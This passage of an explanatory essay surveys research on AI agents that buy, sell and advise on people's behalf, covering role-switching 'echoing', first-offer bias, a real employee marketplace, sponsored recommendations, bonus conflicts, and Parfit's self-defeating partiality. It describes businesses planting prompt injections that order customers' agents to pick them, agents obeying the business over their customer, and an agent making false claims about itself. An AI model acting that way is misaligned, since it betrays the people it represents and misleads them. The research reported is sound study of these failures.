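These failures all produce the same price, so an experiment that records only prices cannot distinguish them. They also need different remedies. Clearer labels for the two parties might keep an agent from changing sides, and asking a few more questions might reveal that Hana cares about the price, but neither would help an agent that is just bad at haggling.

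### Agents that change sides

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of language models did business. One played a customer, and the other played a hotel, a car dealer or a supplier. Each had its own tools, private instructions and a secret scoring rule to maximise. The researchers tried 22 configurations of models as the customer and three as the seller, in more than 2,500 conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the completed conversations for agents that had dropped their role and taken on their partner's, which the researchers call echoing. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

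The rates varied enormously between models, and for some models between kinds of business:

| Model playing the customer | Echoing rate across the three kinds of business |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |

General ability does not explain these differences, since two older Llama models echoed in only about a tenth of conversations. Models that reasoned before each reply echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and more reasoning brought no further improvement. Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer's interests was not enough to prevent echoing either. Requiring each agent to state its role with every message helped most, cutting the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested this way.

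Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that models get more practice during training at playing a business than at playing its customer. A deictic goal could also produce this pattern. In an ordinary chat, an instance that helps "the person writing to me" is helping its user. But when Hana's agent talks to a hotel's agent, every new message comes from the hotel, so an agent that had learned to help whoever was writing would drift towards the hotel's side. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that echoing began, on average, only after about seven turns.

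These rates do not measure how much echoing cost the customers. GPT-4o judged the agents' language as well as their decisions, so an agent that talked like a hotel clerk but still held out for a cheap room could count as echoing. People who checked 150 conversations agreed with its verdicts 91% of the time. Counting completed deals would have missed the problem, though, because 93% of all conversations ended in one. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was released in August 2025 and had some of the lowest echoing rates, so later models may do better.

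### Taking the first offer

An agent can also stay on the customer's side and shop badly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, and a deal that leaves any of them out is worth nothing to her. Her utility is

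U = V × F − P,

where V is what it is worth to her to have the whole request met, F is 1 if the deal meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If Hana's lunch costs 11 euros on average, V is 22. Paying 12 euros at a café with the outdoor seating she asked for gives her a utility of 10, while paying 9 euros at a café without it gives her −9.

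Every agent received its customer's full request, which left little room to misjudge what the customer wanted. When agents also received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility. They did less well when they had to search for themselves. When the list of search results grew from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

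Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list and tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a later one is better, as can happen when a poor match answers first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly why longer lists led to worse choices.

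They also let some businesses cheat. Some falsely claimed to be in a famous restaurant guide, which can mislead an agent about which restaurant suits its customer. Others used *prompt injection*, which means planting text that poses as an instruction to the model, for example that customers' agents must always choose this restaurant. An agent that obeys is taking orders from the business instead of its customer. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to both, and injections often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks.

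Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than bad incentives. The simulation's design partly accounts for this, since nobody rewarded a customer's agent for favouring a business.

### Real people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade on behalf of 69 of the company's employees rather than simulated customers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should behave. Each employee had a budget of 100 dollars. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

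The company ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In sales of the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle, with the same owner and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

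People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent, and they rated its deals almost exactly as fair as the stronger agent's. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to settle it. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent's results, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The participants were also volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents.

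Other incidents did not involve bargaining. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but had not found out whether he needed another. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. Like the shop assistant in the imaginary blazer, it was wrong about itself, but it still arranged the outing, which took place.

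An employee called Mikaela told her agent to buy a present for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The agent was doing what she wanted, even though the purchase was for itself.

### When someone else stands to gain

None of these experiments gave an agent a reason to favour anyone other than its principal, but the companies that provide assistants have interests of their own. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), by May 2026 ChatGPT could show advertisements below its answers for some users on its free and cheapest plans. Companies usually labelled advertisements clearly, and none had publicly documented a system that auctions places within the text of an answer.

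*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. Sponsorship influenced what the models recommended, but the effect disappeared in every model when the user added a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). This suggests that the models could already compare the products on their merits but did not do so by default. Hana would still have to know to ask. The exception was harmful sponsored products, for which *Just Ask for a Table* does not treat educating users as a remedy.

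Conflicts can also arise within an organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines what models recommend when a chief executive's bonus is at stake. In one trial, a company expects operating income of $9.77 million, $30,000 short of the target for a $250,000 bonus. Cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 and take the company past the target. The model worked through this arithmetic before it considered the long-term drawbacks of cancelling.

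Models in this experiment sometimes mentioned the bonus and treated securing it as a business reason for their advice. But if the company pays the bonus, it spends 250,000 dollars to save 75,000, even before counting the lost research. The models may have failed to distinguish the company from the person who runs it. An agent could make that mistake while knowing everyone's name and job, which makes it harder to detect than echoing. The evidence does not establish that the models recognised a conflict and then suppressed it.

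### Whose instructions and whose interests count?

An agent can be loyal only if something settles whom it should serve, and developers now publish rules about this. Anthropic gives Claude three kinds of principal: the company itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
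2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set.
3. Instructions from the developer of an application.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which the context can override.

"My principal" therefore refers to several parties, ranked by authority, and Hana is near the bottom. Quoted text and web pages have no authority by default, so an assistant summarising Omar's email for Hana should not follow the instructions in it.

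OpenAI's models identify who is speaking by the role, such as "developer" or "user", that the application assigns to each message. This is reliable as long as the labels are right, but the "user" label is also a catch-all for other data that developers want to supply. If a developer supplies a hotel's messages this way, Hana's agent receives them under the label that normally marks the person it should help.

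Someone can also have authority over an agent without the agent serving their interests. OpenAI allows a shop to instruct its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products. If Hana uses that assistant, she is talking to the shop's delegate, though it may be as friendly as her own assistant. But OpenAI does not allow its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one of its examples, a user who is short of money asks about paying for an upgrade, and the assistant should tell him that the free plan may be enough.

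Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticizes Anthropic's rules, remarking that the company's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise want the company's interests to have no special weight in Claude's advice. They also let operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against them. Both companies rank their own instructions above those of users, but tell their models not to promote the company's sales at users' expense.

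OpenAI also requires a model to stay within the scope it agreed on with the user, even when going further seems to be in the user's best interest. Before booking a business trip, for example, an assistant might confirm that it may spend up to $4,000 and must finish within 24 hours. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same limits. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 2026 version of these rules concern other matters.

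Writing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledged that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the document. But an agent that breaks the rule about scope is not necessarily disloyal. If it spends 5,000 dollars on a better hotel, it may be trying hard to please its user, which is why OpenAI's rule makes no exception for good intentions.

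### What if every delegate succeeds?

Suppose developers solve all these problems, and every agent stays on its principal's side, knows what she wants and bargains well. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. So we still don't know how well things would go overall if each agent looked after its own principal.

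Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either give her own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give *her* child a greater one. Suppose the smaller benefit is worth 2 and the greater one 3. In each cell below, the first number is what the first parent's child gets, and the second is what the second parent's child gets:

| | Second parent favours her own child | Second parent favours the other child |
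|---|---|---|
| **First parent favours her own child** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **First parent favours the other child** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other parent does, each parent can get their own child 2 more by favouring that child. But if both parents favour their own children, each child gets 2, whereas each would have got 3 if both parents had done the opposite.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but neither parent is selfish or mistaken. The problem arises because their agent-relative aim gives each of them a different child to look after. If both had simply wanted the children to do well, they would have chosen the bottom right cell, where the total is 6 instead of 4. Parfit called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone succeeds in following it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Common-sense morality, which tells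 parents to put their own children first, is self-defeating in this sense whenever parents face such a choice.

The goal "Serve my principal" has the same form. For example, if customers' agents take the first offer they receive, each restaurant's agent has a reason to pay for faster replies. Once they have all paid, no restaurant has an advantage over the others, and each has lost the money it spent.

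Loyal agents do not always do this kind of damage. When Hana and Omar haggle over her machine, any price between 100 and 200 euros leaves both better off than no sale, and a tougher agent on one side mainly changes who gains more. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents that each served only their own customer came close to the best possible total when they had good search results. Loyalty is a problem when each side can gain a little by giving up or destroying something worth more to the other.

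### Agreements, limits and wider goals

Parfit's parents cannot communicate, but software agents usually can, so they might agree to favour each other's principals. Each would still do better for its own principal by breaking the agreement, whether or not the other kept it. The gain is always 2, so a penalty greater than 2 would remove the incentive, if someone could detect the breach and collect the penalty.

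Copies of one model might cooperate without penalties. Let q be the probability that the other delegate makes the same choice. If a delegate favours the other principal, its own principal's expected payoff is 3q. If it favours its own principal, that payoff is 2q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 3q. Favouring the other principal is therefore better when q is above 5/6. This argument uses evidential decision theory, however, and a delegate following causal decision theory would favour its own principal whatever the value of q.

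Hana may also not have authorized her agent to make an agreement that gives anything up for Omar's sake. An agreement that is good for those who make it may also be bad for everyone else. If two shops' agents agree to raise prices, the shops escape a dilemma of their own, but their customers pay more.

Parfit preferred to revise the morality. He thought that where putting one's own child first is self-defeating, parents should do what would be better for all their children, at least if enough others will do the same. A defender of partiality might answer that the rule is meant to guide each parent in what to do for her own child, not to produce the best result for the group. Parfit accepted this kind of reply from egoists, because egoism is a theory about what is rational for one person. He did not accept it for morality, which he regarded as a code for people to follow together.

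A developer's rules resemble a morality in that the developer writes one rule for all its instances and can foresee what will happen when they all follow it, much as Thoma's designer settles many cars' choices at once. The developer could therefore limit how far an instance may go for its user. In its rules, OpenAI already tells models to prefer methods that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users.

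A company can limit only its own models. If Hana's agent accepts limits and Omar's comes from a rival that sets none, Hana may end up in the cell with 0. She then has a reason to switch to the rival, so a company that imposes limits alone risks losing customers. Professions deal with this problem by applying the same rules to all their members. A lawyer may fight hard for her client but may not forge evidence, and the client cannot avoid the rule by hiring another lawyer. Limits on AI agents would probably need similar backing from law or shared standards.

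A third approach is to have the agent care about other people as well as its principal. Suppose it counts a benefit to its own principal in full and multiplies a benefit to anyone else by a weight k between 0 and 1. In Parfit's case, favouring its own principal is worth 2 and favouring the other person is worth 3k. The agent will favour the other person if k is above 2/3, so it does not have to be completely impartial.

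But the same weight would change how the agent sold the espresso machine. Hana gained 60 euros if it went to the dealer for 160. If it went to Omar for 130, she gained 30 and he gained 70. Leaving aside the dealer's gain, an agent with weight k compares 60 with 30 + 70k and sells to Omar if k is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Any weight large enough to solve the parents' problem would therefore cost Hana 30 euros here, with nothing in return.

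Parfit's revision distinguishes the two cases better than a fixed weight does. Both children gain if both parents change their behaviour, whereas Hana loses if her agent sells to Omar. An agent could put its own principal first except where all the principals would do better if their agents did otherwise. It would need to know what the other principals want, and their agents may have reasons to mislead it.

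The agent would also have to decide who counts as affected, since the dealer is a third party too. If the machine is worth 250 euros to him, he gains 90 by buying it for 160, and the total gain from the sale is 150, compared with 100 from selling to Omar. An agent that wanted to be generous to everyone would then sell to the dealer, just as a loyal one would.
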